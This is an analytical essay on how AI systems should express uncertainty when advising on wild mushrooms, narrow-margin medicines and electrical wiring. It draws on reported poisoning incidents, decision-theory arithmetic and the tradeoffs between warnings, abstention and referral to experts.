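# How AI systems should express uncertainty in instructions where one error can kill

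## Why one wrong instruction can kill, and what uncertainty means here

People now ask AI systems practical questions about the physical world. They use chatbots, which write replies with a language model trained on vast amounts of text, and phone apps that name a plant or fungus from a photograph. Most of these questions are harmless, but for a few, a wrong answer can kill. People ask whether a mushroom they photographed in a wood is edible, how many tablets to take for a fever, or how to replace a cracked plug on a kettle.

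In all three cases, the harm is severe, it becomes irreversible past a certain point, and the person gets no useful warning before it is done. A baker who follows bad advice can see the problem in the loaf and try again next week, but a poisonous mushroom can taste good. There are at least four competing answers to how a system should express doubt when it cannot be certain and the person cannot safely find out by trying.

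### Why the hazards give no early signal

The death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) and several of its relatives contain amatoxins, poisons that cooking does not destroy. They pass from the gut into the liver and interfere with protein production there until the cells die. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues) reports that stomach pain, vomiting and diarrhoea often begin more than six hours after the meal, and that liver blood tests may still be normal then. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average delay at eight to ten hours. It also reports that within about two days the vomiting eases and the patient seems to recover, while the damage to the liver and kidneys continues. Doctors who mistake the first illness for ordinary gastroenteritis may send the patient home. Because symptoms take hours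 to appear, a forager who eats one slice and feels well an hour later cannot conclude that the mushroom is safe.

A small group of medicines, called narrow therapeutic index drugs, work without serious side effects only within a narrow range of doses. *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the blood thinner warfarin and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine as examples. Small differences in the dose of such a drug can cause life-threatening reactions or leave the illness untreated. Doctors monitor these patients with laboratory tests because a patient may not feel whether a dose is too high or too low.

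An overdose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) can be deceptive because a person may feel nothing for the first 24 hours, or only some nausea and stomach pain. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, a paper on medicines that harm children's livers, reports that liver failure peaks at 72 to 96 hours. This is why North Tees and Hartlepool NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north-east England, tells patients who have taken too much to get help even if they feel well. Hospitals have a drug that can stop the damage, but someone who feels fine has little reason to go and ask for it.

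Electrical danger is even harder to see, because a copper conductor looks the same live or dead. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, says in its *Electrical FAQs* that contact with anything above about 50 volts of alternating current can injure. British mains runs at 230 volts. HSE's *Introduction to electrical safety* describes an accident in a café where someone had refitted a plug wrongly to the lead of a refrigerated display cabinet, which put the cabinet's metal casing at mains voltage. A 19-year-old man touched the casing and died, and his sister received two shocks from it before she realised what had happened to him. Training doesn't enable people to sense live metal either. *Safe Isolation* (2024), a guide from the British charity Electrical Safety First, recounts the death of an electrician who stripped a cable while its circuit-breaker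 was on and then touched the copper. HSE also cautions that many plug-in socket testers miss certain faults and can show a dangerous socket as safe.

Symptoms of mushroom poisoning can be delayed, which leaves hours in which treatment might work if somebody suspects the cause. "See a doctor if you feel unwell" is therefore late advice, because the reader would wait for symptoms before getting help. The same advice is close to useless for someone wiring a plug, since a shock from the mains may leave no time to get help.

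### The parts of an answer

Arguments about how AI systems should talk about danger often get stuck on vocabulary, so it helps to examine an invented reply. Suppose someone sends an app a photograph of a mushroom, and the app says it is "probably" a field mushroom, a common edible species. The app adds that this identification is wrong if the stem has a sac at its base. It warns that death caps can look similar and destroy the liver, so the person should dig up the whole stem before deciding, and it notes that AI can make mistakes.

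A verdict is the direct answer to the question that decides what the reader does, such as "edible," "take two" or "safe to touch." A confidence cue is anything in the answer that indicates how sure the system is, such as the word "probably," a percentage, a ranked list of species or an assured tone. Even a reply with no hedging carries a strong confidence cue.

The remark about the sac is a caveat, a statement that limits the answer, here by giving a condition under which it fails. The sentence about death caps is a warning because it names a hazard, its consequence and a way to avoid it. "AI can make mistakes" is a disclaimer, a general statement that the system may err or that it gives no professional advice, without reference to a particular hazard. A reader can act on the caveat and the warning by looking at the stem, but can't tell from the disclaimer what to look at.

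A system can also abstain, which means declining to give a verdict when its doubt passes a set limit, or refer the person to a human expert or service, such as a poison centre, a pharmacist or an electrician. The two often go together, but a system can abstain without referring the person anywhere. A hold point is a step in a set of instructions where the person must stop until a stated check has been passed. For example, Electrical Safety First requires electricians to prove a conductor dead before they touch it.

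A lookalike is a toxic species that resembles an edible one. Over-reliance is acting on a wrong answer because the system gave it. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated system labels a hundred answers "90% sure", about ninety of them are correct. A system that gives 50% confidence and is correct half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is too inaccurate to rely on when deciding what is safe to eat.

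### Three kinds of doubt

"90% sure" also leaves the source of the remaining 10% of doubt unclear. An answer can be unsafe because the facts are uncertain, because the system does not know enough about the person asking, or because the person may make a mistake when following correct instructions, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

The most familiar kind of doubt is about facts, such as which species someone has found, what the highest safe dose of a drug is, or which terminal takes the brown wire. A better model or a human expert can reduce this doubt. It can persist with wild mushrooms because edible and toxic species of *Amanita* are hard to tell apart by appearance alone, especially, as Brandecker and colleagues note, for inexperienced foragers.

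A chatbot can know every relevant general fact and still give a fatal answer because it doesn't know the person's situation. North Tees and Hartlepool NHS Foundation Trust gives the adult limit for paracetamol as eight 500-milligram tablets, or 4 grams, in 24 hours. Whether a particular adult may take two more tablets tonight depends on how much paracetamol they have taken in the past 24 hours, and several other medicines contain it under different brand names. A child's dose also depends on body weight, and *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* lists miscalculated doses among the causes of accidental poisoning.

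A photograph also leaves out information. The software company Quesma tested several AI models on pictures of poisonous mushrooms, and the replies it published list some of what is missing: the base of the stem, the smell, the habitat, and the spore print (the pattern of spores that a cap leaves on paper over some hours). The doubt seems to be partly about the species and partly about the situation, and a rough test can separate the two. If a first-rate expert would still be unsure given the same question and picture, more knowledge will not help and the system has to ask for more information. By that test, much of the doubt about photographed mushrooms is about the situation, since a seasoned mycologist, according to Quesma, "declines to decide" from a single photo.

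Another kind of doubt is whether the person will carry out the answer correctly. Methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, treats psoriasis and rheumatoid arthritis when patients take it once a week. Taken daily by mistake, it can kill, and Medsafe (2025), New Zealand's medicines regulator, asks health professionals to check that patients and their carers understand the weekly schedule. The instruction "one dose a week" is correct, but a reader used to daily tablets may still take it every day. Replacing a plug carries the same danger. HSE considers many people able to do it, yet one misplaced wire was enough in the café. A test that grades only the text of an answer cannot detect this kind of doubt, because the text may be perfect.

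### When a small chance is too large

How much doubt is too much? Decision theory has a simple rule for the case where one outcome is lethal. Act only if the chance of the lethal outcome, multiplied by its cost, is less than the benefit of acting. With *p* for the chance of death, *L* for the cost of death and *B* for the benefit over the next best option, the condition is

*p* × *L* < *B*, or equally *p* < *B* / *L*.

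The second form is more useful because it gives the highest acceptable chance of death and needs only a ratio. Suppose a forager considers dying 100,000 times worse than missing a dinner of wild mushrooms. He should eat them only if the chance of dying from the meal is below 1 in 100,000. *B* is small because he can buy mushrooms in a shop instead.

If the forager now uses an identification tool that is right 86 times in 100, it gives 14 wrong answers in 100. If a tenth of those errors call a deadly species edible, and he eats the mushroom each time, 1.4 answers in 100 lead him to eat a deadly mushroom. These figures are illustrative too, although the tool's accuracy is close to what researchers have measured. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in the Australian local paper Sentinel-Times, reported a test of 12 tools in which the best failed almost one time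 in seven.

The last number needed is how often such a meal kills. Brandecker and colleagues give a fatality rate of 10% to 20% for amatoxin poisoning even with medical care, and four of the 39 patients in the northern California outbreak they describe died. A summary from the University of Maryland School of Medicine gives a slightly lower rate, 8.8% of 148 suspected American cases. All these rates describe patients whose poisoning doctors knew about. Milder cases probably go unreported, which would lower the rate per deadly meal, but people who never reach a hospital may fare worse. Ten per cent is a reasonable round figure near the low end.

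At a 10% fatality rate, 1.4 deadly meals per 100 cause 1.4 deaths per 1,000 meals, which is 140 times the forager's ceiling. The rule would permit the meal only if he valued his life at fewer than about 700 mushroom dinners. The calculation also assumes that he eats alone. If his family shares the meal, the expected number of deaths rises with the number of people eating.

One weakness of the rule is that it counts death as the only harm, which leaves out the liver transplants. It also works best when the person who gains bears the risk, and the café customer gained nothing from the badly fitted plug. More seriously, refusing to act can kill too. The FDA notes that too little of a narrow therapeutic index drug can cause serious treatment failure, for example in epilepsy, so a patient who gets no answer about a missed dose may also be in danger. When either choice could lead to a death, doing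 nothing is not automatically the cautious option, although it nearly always is with the mushroom.

The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in the instructions. If a job has ten steps, each goes right 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all ten go right is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%. Roughly one attempt in ten therefore goes wrong somewhere. For the whole job to go right 99% of the time, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

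Real steps are seldom independent, since a person who has switched off the wrong circuit will probably misjudge what follows as well. When errors cluster like this, the whole job is more likely to succeed than if they were independent. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed together between 90% and 99% of the time, however the failures are linked. Most of those failures will also be harmless, such as a loose screw in a plug's cover, but a live wire in the earth terminal can kill anyone who touches the casing.

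Average accuracy, the share of answers or steps that are right, is therefore the wrong measure for questions like these. A rival to the forager's tool might be right 95 times in 100 but call a deadly species edible in half of its errors. It would rank far higher on accuracy, yet it would make 2.5 deadly errors per 100 answers, compared with 1.4 for the forager's tool. A third tool might be wrong 30 times in 100 and kill nobody, because its only errors were confusing one edible species with another or calling an edible mushroom poisonous.

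The important number is the rate of the lethal error among the questions people really ask. This rate can be high even where most errors are harmless. In an earlier test by Quesma, AI models identified photographed death caps as an edible species 17% of the time. The rate also changes with the season. In a wet autumn, when death caps are plentiful, the same tool's errors will kill more people than they did the year before.

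There are four main views of what a system should do about this. One is that it should give no verdict on such questions and refer the person to a human expert. Another is that it should answer and state how sure it is, so the person can weigh the risk. A third is that it should answer and warn about the specific hazard. The fourth is that the instructions should include hold points, where the person has to stop until a test gives the right result.

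## What the poisoning and incident records show

Which of these views looks best depends partly on how answers have failed so far. Journalists and doctors have described a handful of cases in which someone fell ill after following an AI system's answer, and one in which a shop's chatbot gave wiring instructions it should have withheld. Some of the answers contained a false verdict, one expressed doubt in the wrong place, several left out a unit or a condition, and one included a warning that the user did not follow.

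In 2023, large numbers of books reportedly written by AI, including mushroom guides, appeared on Amazon, and the company limited how many titles one person could self-publish in a day. Public Citizen (2024), an American consumer group, described that episode and warned that people had already gone to hospital after relying solely on AI tools that misidentified wild mushrooms as edible. Every reader of a bad guidebook gets the same text, so an expert can check it and a shop can withdraw it. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, and usually nobody else reads it.

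### False verdicts

In the summer of 2026, a family of three from Wuhan went on a hill walk and picked wild mushrooms that looked like *jizong*, a prized edible kind. According to *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026), a report in the newspaper *Changjiang Daily* (长江日报), an AI identification tool labelled the mushrooms "non-toxic", and the family cooked and ate them. All three began vomiting soon afterwards. The mother gave her nine-year-old son salt water to make him vomit up the rest, and he seemed better and went to bed. Early the next morning all three were vomiting again and went to hospital, where the boy's liver failed from amatoxin poisoning. He spent eight days in intensive care and recovered.

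A second account, *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), appeared a month later in 人民日报健康客户端, the health service of the *People's Daily*. It adds that the boy's liver tests were only mildly abnormal when he arrived. Overnight, one measure rose from about 1.5 times to 10 times the normal level, and it later passed 100 times. This account needs some caution because its headline describes a girl of four in intensive care, but its text describes a boy of nine.

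The two accounts also differ on what the tool communicated. In the first, it wrongly called the mushrooms non-toxic, while in the second it only failed to indicate that they were toxic, so the parents may have concluded on their own that they were safe. A company could block the word "non-toxic" with a simple filter, but a reply that only named an edible species would pass the filter, and people would probably still eat the mushrooms.

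The parents, in the later account, claimed many years of experience and used the tool only as an extra precaution. Such a precaution is prudent if the two checks are independent. Suppose an experienced picker and a tool each mistake a toxic mushroom for an edible one 10% of the time. With independent errors, both would be wrong together only 1% of the time. But both judge by appearance, so a lookalike that fools the picker is likely to fool the tool as well. In the worst case, they are wrong together 10% of the time, and the second opinion makes the picker more confident but no safer.

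A man in Zhuji, a city in eastern China, had a similar experience that summer with mushrooms he picked near his home. An AI tool labelled them non-toxic, and he cooked them for lunch. By the afternoon he had watery diarrhoea and aching arms. His level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, was 100 times normal, according to *经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) that draws on the local paper. His muscle was breaking down and his kidneys had failed. He too recovered after intensive care.

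The report does not name the tool, but it describes a check on 18 August in which a reporter questioned several leading AI tools and each replied that it could not reliably tell poisonous mushrooms apart. That is the right answer, but it is weak evidence about what the man in Zhuji saw, because he may have used a different tool or an earlier version. A system can also disclaim the ability when asked about it and still name a species when sent a photograph.

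### Doubt between two safe options

The Japanese case is more instructive about uncertainty because the AI system's answer did express some. In November 2025 a man in his seventies gathered wild mushrooms in Nara Prefecture and thought they might be shiitake or oyster mushrooms. SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), an English retelling of Japanese news reports, says he first took them to a botanical garden, but the staff were unavailable and he did not want to wait. He instead sent a photograph to an AI system, which replied that they were "either shiitake or oyster mushrooms" and edible.

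He grilled them, and about half an hour later he began to vomit. A museum and the city health department identified the mushrooms as *tsukiyotake*, a poisonous species that people often confuse with edible ones. He recovered fully.

The word "either" honestly conveyed doubt about the mushroom's name, but the man needed to know whether he could eat it, and the reply expressed no doubt about that. Suppose a system puts the chances at 50% shiitake, 40% oyster mushroom and 10% *tsukiyotake*. If it lists only the two most likely candidates, it leaves out the 10% chance of a mushroom that could put the reader in hospital. The reader learns that the identification is uncertain, but also wrongly infers that the uncertainty is harmless.

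One Japanese commenter quoted by SoraNews24 asked why the man would trust a system that couldn't decide between shiitake and oyster mushrooms. Another pointed out that the two don't even look similar. That is the better clue, because an answer that names two mushrooms that look different may mean the photograph doesn't fit either of them well. But the man would have needed some knowledge of mushrooms to see this, and the reply also matched what he already believed.

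The case is also relevant to referral. He had tried to consult people who might have known, and he turned to the AI system because they were not there.

### Missing units and conditions

The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that a 45-year-old man in Hangzhou, surnamed Wu, asked an AI platform how to treat cold sores. It recommended valacyclovir, an antiviral drug, and gave the dose as a number of pills without stating the total in grams. Wu bought an imported version with three times as much of the drug in each pill as the versions commonly sold in China, and took eight.

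The reply gave the number of pills to take but not the amount of drug in each. If that number was meant for the usual Chinese pills, it may have been correct, but the same number of the imported pills tripled the dose. Several days later Wu felt tired and sick, assumed he had a cold, and took cold medicine, which further strained his kidneys. In hospital his blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, was about ten times what it had been at a check-up a few months earlier. It returned to normal within five days of treatment.

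A confidence percentage would not have helped Wu, because the system could have been 99% sure of the standard dose, and right, without knowing which box he was holding. Asking for the strength printed on the box would have removed that uncertainty. So would giving the dose in milligrams, provided Wu then did the division correctly.

A case of bromide poisoning involved an even simpler missing condition, a warning not to eat the substance. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical journal report, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months replacing salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. His blood bromide reached 1,700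 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range. He began to hallucinate, tried to leave the hospital, and spent three weeks there before he recovered.

His doctors never saw the conversation. They guessed from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, both now several generations old. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The reply said that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The remark about context was true but gave a reader almost nothing to act on, because it did not identify the context in which bromide is a poison. The doctors' test shows that the model could produce such an answer, but their patient may have received a different one. By his own account, he had read that the swap was possible "though likely for other purposes,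 such as cleaning".

The electrical case involved no reported injury. A customer of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, asked the company's AI assistant how to replace the plug on an extension cord, and it gave six steps. The customer lived in Queensland, where only a licensed electrician may do that work, as the retail journalist Harry Booth reported. In Britain, where HSE considers many people able to replace a plug, a similar reply might have been reasonable. The reply didn't account for the customer's location, which the assistant could have asked for.

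Bunnings changed the assistant to give a referral when users ask about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work. It also put a notice above the chat box saying that the advice is general and that a qualified tradesperson should handle such work. The referral changes the answer itself, while the notice depends on customers reading text that appears whether they ask about wiring or paint.

Electrical harm from a bad answer would also be hard to trace. A miswired plug can work for months, and it may then injure someone other than the person who fitted it, as in the café accident. An investigator who opens the plug can see the misplaced wire but would have no reason to look for a chat history.

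### A warning the user did not follow

In June 2026 Li Liang, a vice-president of the Chinese company Douyin Group, responded to complaints that its chatbot Doubao had misidentified a mushroom and that a user had been poisoned. Luo (罗, 2026) reported his account in the *Beijing News* article *抖音副总裁李亮回应“豆包误判蘑菇致用户中毒”*. The user had photographed mushrooms picked in a residential compound, and Doubao identified them as *jituigu*, an edible species known in English as the shaggy ink cap.

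According to the company, the reply also said that this species is extremely easy to confuse with the highly toxic green-spored parasol, which causes severe gastroenteritis. It strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they had been "picked in the wild", and added that a photograph alone cannot rule out toxic lookalikes. The user ate the mushrooms despite this proper warning.

This warning had at least two weaknesses, so its failure does not show that warnings in general do not work. The advice not to eat applied only to wild mushrooms, and these came from among blocks of flats, so a reader could honestly have decided that it did not cover them. Li treated the residential compound as a separate matter, cautioning that anything growing there may carry pesticides. The warning also left the user to decide whether it applied, because the system had no information about where the mushrooms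 came from. A flat "do not eat these" would have avoided the problem.

The warning may also have understated the danger. *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China*, an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports acute kidney failure, which is much worse than gastroenteritis. That detail is uncertain, since an AI system wrote the entry and Luo's report does not mention kidney failure. The entry also attributes the harm to the user's "blind trust" in the AI. If the company's account is right, that explanation fits poorly, because someone who blindly trusted the whole reply would have thrown the mushrooms away. The user may have trusted the name and discounted the rest, or stopped reading after the name.

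All of this relies on the wording the company released, and the company had an interest in showing that it had warned the user. Luo's report includes no statement from the user.

### Poisonings without AI

Mushroom poisoning was a problem long before people could ask AI systems for advice. American records from 1999 to 2016 contain at least 133,000 cases, including 704 of major harm and 52 deaths, according to figures reported by Gizmodo. That is roughly 7,400 cases and three deaths a year. In China, *Mushroom Poisoning Outbreaks*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, reports 505 incidents in 2023, with 1,303 patients and 16 deaths. Each incident affected between two and three people on average, as one would expect when families share a dish. Li and colleagues reported 599 incidents for 2024. The three Chinese AI cases from the summer of 2026 are very few compared with these totals, although nobody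 knows how many others went unnoticed.

California's poison control system usually receives reports of fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year. During the northern California outbreak, it recorded 39 between 18 November 2025 and 17 March 2026. Four patients died and three others needed liver transplants. Brandecker and colleagues describe the outbreak as the largest of its kind in the United States in decades.

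Many of these patients had relied on their memory of foraging similar-looking mushrooms in other countries, and between them they spoke at least six languages other than English. A 49-year-old man ate mushrooms that resembled ones he had eaten in Mexico, and died after a week in hospital. His memory of the Mexican mushrooms may have been accurate, but it gave him no information about which toxic species grow in California, so he reached much the same false conclusion that the family in Wuhan got from a tool.

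The experts' record in the outbreak is mixed. Emergency department staff diagnosed a 29-year-old man who had eaten 20 mushrooms with gastroenteritis and sent him home. He came back the next day and died four days later. But state officials and local mycologists identified a second deadly species, the western destroying angel, from photographs that patients supplied. A photograph is evidently sometimes enough for an expert, but these experts already knew that the people who had eaten the mushrooms were ill. A forager who asks before eating a mushroom can't give them that information.

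Brandecker and colleagues do not mention apps or chatbots, but some patients may have used them, since much of the patient information is missing, including how many mushrooms some patients ate. Cases in the outbreak rose to about eight times their usual level, which investigators attributed to heavy rain and enormous blooms of *Amanita*.

Even the heavy rain doesn't explain every case, because it came in late November and the first two patients had fallen ill around 12 November. According to UC Davis Health's *What you need to know about wild mushroom poisoning* (2025), by December poison centre staff in Sacramento had dealt with 358 cases of people eating mushrooms since 1 August, 204 of which needed medical evaluation. Most of those were evidently not amatoxin poisonings, so the reported size of the problem could be 358, 204 or 39, depending on which cases are counted.

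### Did AI cause the French rise?

The poison centre in Bordeaux, France, recorded 211 cases of mushroom poisoning in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October 2026, up from 74 in October 2025. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, attributes the increase to AI and reports that the head of the centre wants people to stop using identification apps to check what they have picked. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, more cautiously reports that French specialists "suspect" a link.

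The rise is too large to be chance. The question is how much of it AI could explain, and some simple arithmetic sets a limit. Let *U* be the number of meals that people check with an AI tool, *k* the number of recorded poisonings per checked meal, and *C* the number of poisonings among everyone else. The total is then

*C* + *kU*.

If only *U* changes from one year to the next, the total cannot grow by a larger factor than *U* does, because *C* stays the same. Cases in Bordeaux grew by a factor of 2.85. If AI use alone caused the rise, the number of AI-checked meals must have grown by at least that factor in a year. That minimum rests on the extreme assumption that AI tools were behind every poisoning in 2025. If they were behind only half, or 37 of the 74, the other 37 cases would recur in 2026, leaving 174 attributable to AI, nearly five times as many as the year before.

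A new habit could grow that much, but this one was not brand new. In September 2025, Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Hausse des intoxications avec les champignons*, was already blaming recognition apps, along with other causes, for confusions between species. So people were already blaming apps for a rise in poisonings in the autumn that now serves as the low baseline. AI could also have caused more harm without more use if people moved from specialised apps to chatbots that make more mistakes, which would raise *k*. Leduc does not say how many of the 211 patients had used an app or a chatbot, so neither *k* nor *U* can be estimated.

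The season is the obvious alternative explanation. Mushroom crops vary a great deal with rain and temperature, and in a good autumn more people go foraging and find mushrooms faster. In California, cases rose far more than threefold when *Amanita* mushrooms were abundant, so a threefold rise can occur without a new technology. October 2025 may also have been an unusually poor month for mushrooms around Bordeaux, which would make an ordinary October look like a surge by comparison.

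Comparing regions could help show whether AI or the weather explains the rise in cases. Bordeaux and Strasbourg have much the same phones and chatbots but different rainfall. If cases rose by a similar factor everywhere, regardless of how many mushrooms there were, AI would be the more likely explanation, whereas the weather alone could explain a rise limited to places where mushrooms were plentiful.

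France probably had more mushroom poisonings in September 2026 than in September 2025, but the national counts cover periods too different to show how many more. ANSES, the French food safety agency, counted nearly 500 cases in September 2026 and more than 200 in early October. This fits the total of 700 since September that *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reported on 21 October. The year before, *Mushroom picking* (ANSES, 2025) reported about 500 cases since 1 July, with a clear increase from early September and the peak still to come.

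AI might have raised the number of recorded cases without causing any poisonings. *«Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?»* (France-Guyane, 2026) reports that worried people have been calling French poison centres in large numbers after AI searches. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) puts the increase in calls at up to 140%. If some callers had mild stomach trouble after eating mushrooms and would previously have stayed at home, their cases now enter the statistics.

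AI tools probably contributed to some of the French poisonings, since people use them and they make mistakes. The claim that they tripled the number is unproven, and a big mushroom season seems at least as likely to have caused most of the increase.

### What the records leave out

None of these records has a denominator, so they can't show how common such harm is. Suppose that three people suffer amatoxin poisoning after asking an AI system about a mushroom. If 3,000 people asked and then ate, the poisoning rate is one in 1,000. At 10% fatality, the chance of death is one in 10,000, ten times the limit for the forager who values his life at 100,000 dinners. If three million people asked and then ate, the chance of death is one in ten million, well below his limit. Newspapers would report the same three poisonings in either case. A fair judgement would also need the rate among people who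 decide from memory or a guidebook, as many would without the tool.

The exact wording of the answers is nearly as scarce. The Doubao reply comes from the company, and the Japanese one comes from a retelling in another language. For the two "non-toxic" verdicts, the records give only that word. This is a serious gap for studying how to express uncertainty, because "non-toxic", "probably non-toxic" and "looks like *jizong*" are different failures, but a frightened patient might report all three as "the AI said it was fine".

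The cases that reach the press are also unrepresentative, because a poisoning is more likely to make the news if it involves a chatbot than if it involves an old field guide. None of the AI cases described here is known to have ended in death. AI errors may happen to have been milder so far, but some deaths may also not have been linked to AI, since someone who dies alone can't tell a doctor what the tool said. California's health department is working to require doctors to report amatoxin poisoning, which should improve the count. The reports will add little evidence about AI unless someone also asks each patient which tool they used and saves the tool's answer.

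The largest gap in the records is the poisonings that warnings prevented. If a hundred people received the Doubao warning and ninety-nine threw their mushrooms away, only the one who ate them would appear in the records. Incident reports therefore make warnings look less effective than they are, by an unknown amount. Refusals look better in these reports than they are. If a chatbot declines to tell a man with epilepsy what to do about a missed tablet, and he has a seizure that night, the hospital will record the seizure and probably never hear about the chatbot.

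## Giving no verdict and sending the person to an expert

When a wrong answer could kill, the most cautious response is to give no verdict and send the person to someone who can examine the mushroom, the prescription or the plug. Health agencies, poison centres and electrical regulators give the public similar advice.

In 2025 ANSES advised, "Do not rely on smartphone recognition apps." For autumn 2026, it also advises people with the slightest doubt to eat nothing from the harvest until a pharmacist or a mycology association has checked it. Versions of the rule on apps differ. The Connexion's *Wild mushroom poisoning on increase in France* gives it as a ban on eating any mushroom identified with an app, while a machine translation on the French government's website forbids eating mushrooms only if they were identified by an app "alone". Read literally, the stricter version would rule out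 a mushroom that a pharmacist had approved if an app had identified it first. ANSES presumably means the weaker version, which lets people use an app for a first guess.

Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux poison centre, wants a total ban on using mushroom-recognition apps to decide whether a harvest is safe to eat, according to Leduc. Researchers at the Paris centre took a similar position after a family of three who used an app were severely poisoned. They tested two apps on photographs from the public, and Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *gare aux applis tueuses* reports that the apps got the species wrong more than half the time. The researchers acknowledged that the apps flag some species as deadly, but still wanted people never to eat a mushroom on an app's advice. Their study was unfinished, and the photographs came from people who feared they had eaten something poisonous, so toxic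 mushrooms were probably more common in the photographs than in an ordinary basket.

Chinese officials and doctors go further. The food safety office of Sichuan province told a press conference in July 2026 that AI verdicts are unlikely to be accurate and that even local people can misjudge. Deng Youping, head of paediatrics at the hospital that treated the nine-year-old boy from Wuhan, advises people not to pick, buy or eat wild mushrooms, as 人民日报健康客户端 reported. People who follow his advice don't need the expert check recommended in the French advice, which assumes that people will go on foraging.

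The Blue Ridge Poison Center in Virginia tells people not to rely on Google or AI for any kind of poisoning and to call its specially trained staff. Its director, Chris Holstege, calls them "the calm, expert voice you can trust" in Augusta Free Press' *UVA Health Blue Ridge Poison Center*. The Queensland Government tells householders on its electrical safety website, "Don't do your own electrical work," and directs them to a licensed electrician.

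### The argument and its premises

For mushrooms, the argument runs as follows:

1. No photograph can rule out a lethal lookalike.
2. Death is so great a loss that no meal is worth any chance of it.
3. An expert who can examine the mushroom is available.
4. The system should therefore give no verdict and refer the person to that expert.

The claim about photographs is strong. A photograph can miss the smell and the base of the stem, and Leduc points out that it can also miss the firmness of the flesh and the exact colour of the gills. An identification tool finds the labelled pictures most similar to the one it receives, without checking the features that would rule out every alternative. According to 人民日报健康客户端, companies have publicly conceded that a picture cannot completely rule out toxic lookalikes.

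The experts in California who recognised the western destroying angel from patients' photographs were confirming a danger, which is easier than excluding one. A single clear feature may be enough to call a mushroom deadly, while calling it safe means ruling out every deadly species that looks like it. So the premise supports withholding a verdict of "edible" much better than it supports withholding "poisonous". The premise also applies mainly to a single photograph, since pictures of the underside, the whole stem and a spore print remove some of the doubt.

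The argument for giving no verdict doesn't carry over well to medicines or wiring. A pharmacist who gets a question about paracetamol over the phone works from facts that a chatbot could also ask for, such as the strength printed on the box, the time of the last dose and the other medicines the person has taken. The correct terminal for each wire in a British plug is also well known. Regulators who restrict electrical work can instead argue that the householder may do the job badly and somebody else may touch the result. But they disagree about how far to take this, as the different rules on plugs in Queensland and Britain show.

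If death were an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero would be unacceptable, including the chance that the pharmacist makes a mistake or that the forager crashes on the way to the pharmacy. The loss must therefore be finite, so some chance of death is small enough to accept. People who favour giving no verdict can concede this without weakening their case much, because a dinner is worth so little compared with a life. They can also concede that most poisonings are mild, because their case rests on the few that are severe or fatal. Of the 1,363 people with symptoms who contacted French poison centres about mushrooms in the second half of 2024, ANSES classed 3.1% as severe cases, and three people died.

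The weakest premise is that an expert will be available. ANSES mentions "some pharmacists", which implies that others can't identify mushrooms, and suggests finding out before the trip who nearby can help. The man in Nara found nobody free at the botanical garden. Poison centres in France answer the phone day and night, but their main job is to help people who may already have swallowed something. Electricians charge for a visit, and someone who needs a working kettle or heater may not be able to afford one.

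### Abstention and its price

A system can withhold verdicts on a whole subject, such as wild mushrooms, or only when its estimated confidence falls below a limit the developer has set. Raising the limit usually reduces the share of wrong answers among those the system still gives, but it also reduces the number of questions the system answers.

Under the decision rule for lethal outcomes, the chance that acting on the verdict kills the forager must be below 1 in 100,000. Deadly species kill about one in ten people who eat them, so the chance that the mushroom belongs to one must be below 1 in 10,000. The system could be far less sure of the exact species, provided that all the likely candidates are harmless.

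A system may have to abstain on most questions to meet such a limit. Suppose the forager's tool, which makes 140 deadly errors in 10,000 answers, abstains on the half of questions where its confidence is lowest. If that removes 100 of the deadly errors, 40 remain in 5,000 answers, a rate of 0.8%. If it instead abstains on nine questions in ten and makes three deadly errors in the remaining 1,000 answers, the rate falls to 0.3%, still 30 times the limit, and 9,000 people get no verdict. These figures are invented, and a tool with better confidence estimates would do better.

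However, the information in the photograph limits how certain any system can be. Suppose that one in every 200 mushrooms that look like the one in the picture is a death cap, and that it differs from the others only underground. Even the best possible system could then be only 99.5% sure that the mushroom is safe. The remaining 0.5% chance is 50 times too high, so the system must abstain on every picture of that kind. Under a limit set for lethal errors, the system could give a verdict only when no deadly species resembles the mushroom, or when the person supplies more than a picture.

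It would also be hard to show that a system met the limit. If a system makes no deadly errors in *n* independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 verdicts of "edible" without a deadly error, on photographs like those people send. With a limit this low, a rule of never calling a wild mushroom edible is not much stricter than a confidence limit, and it is far easier to check.

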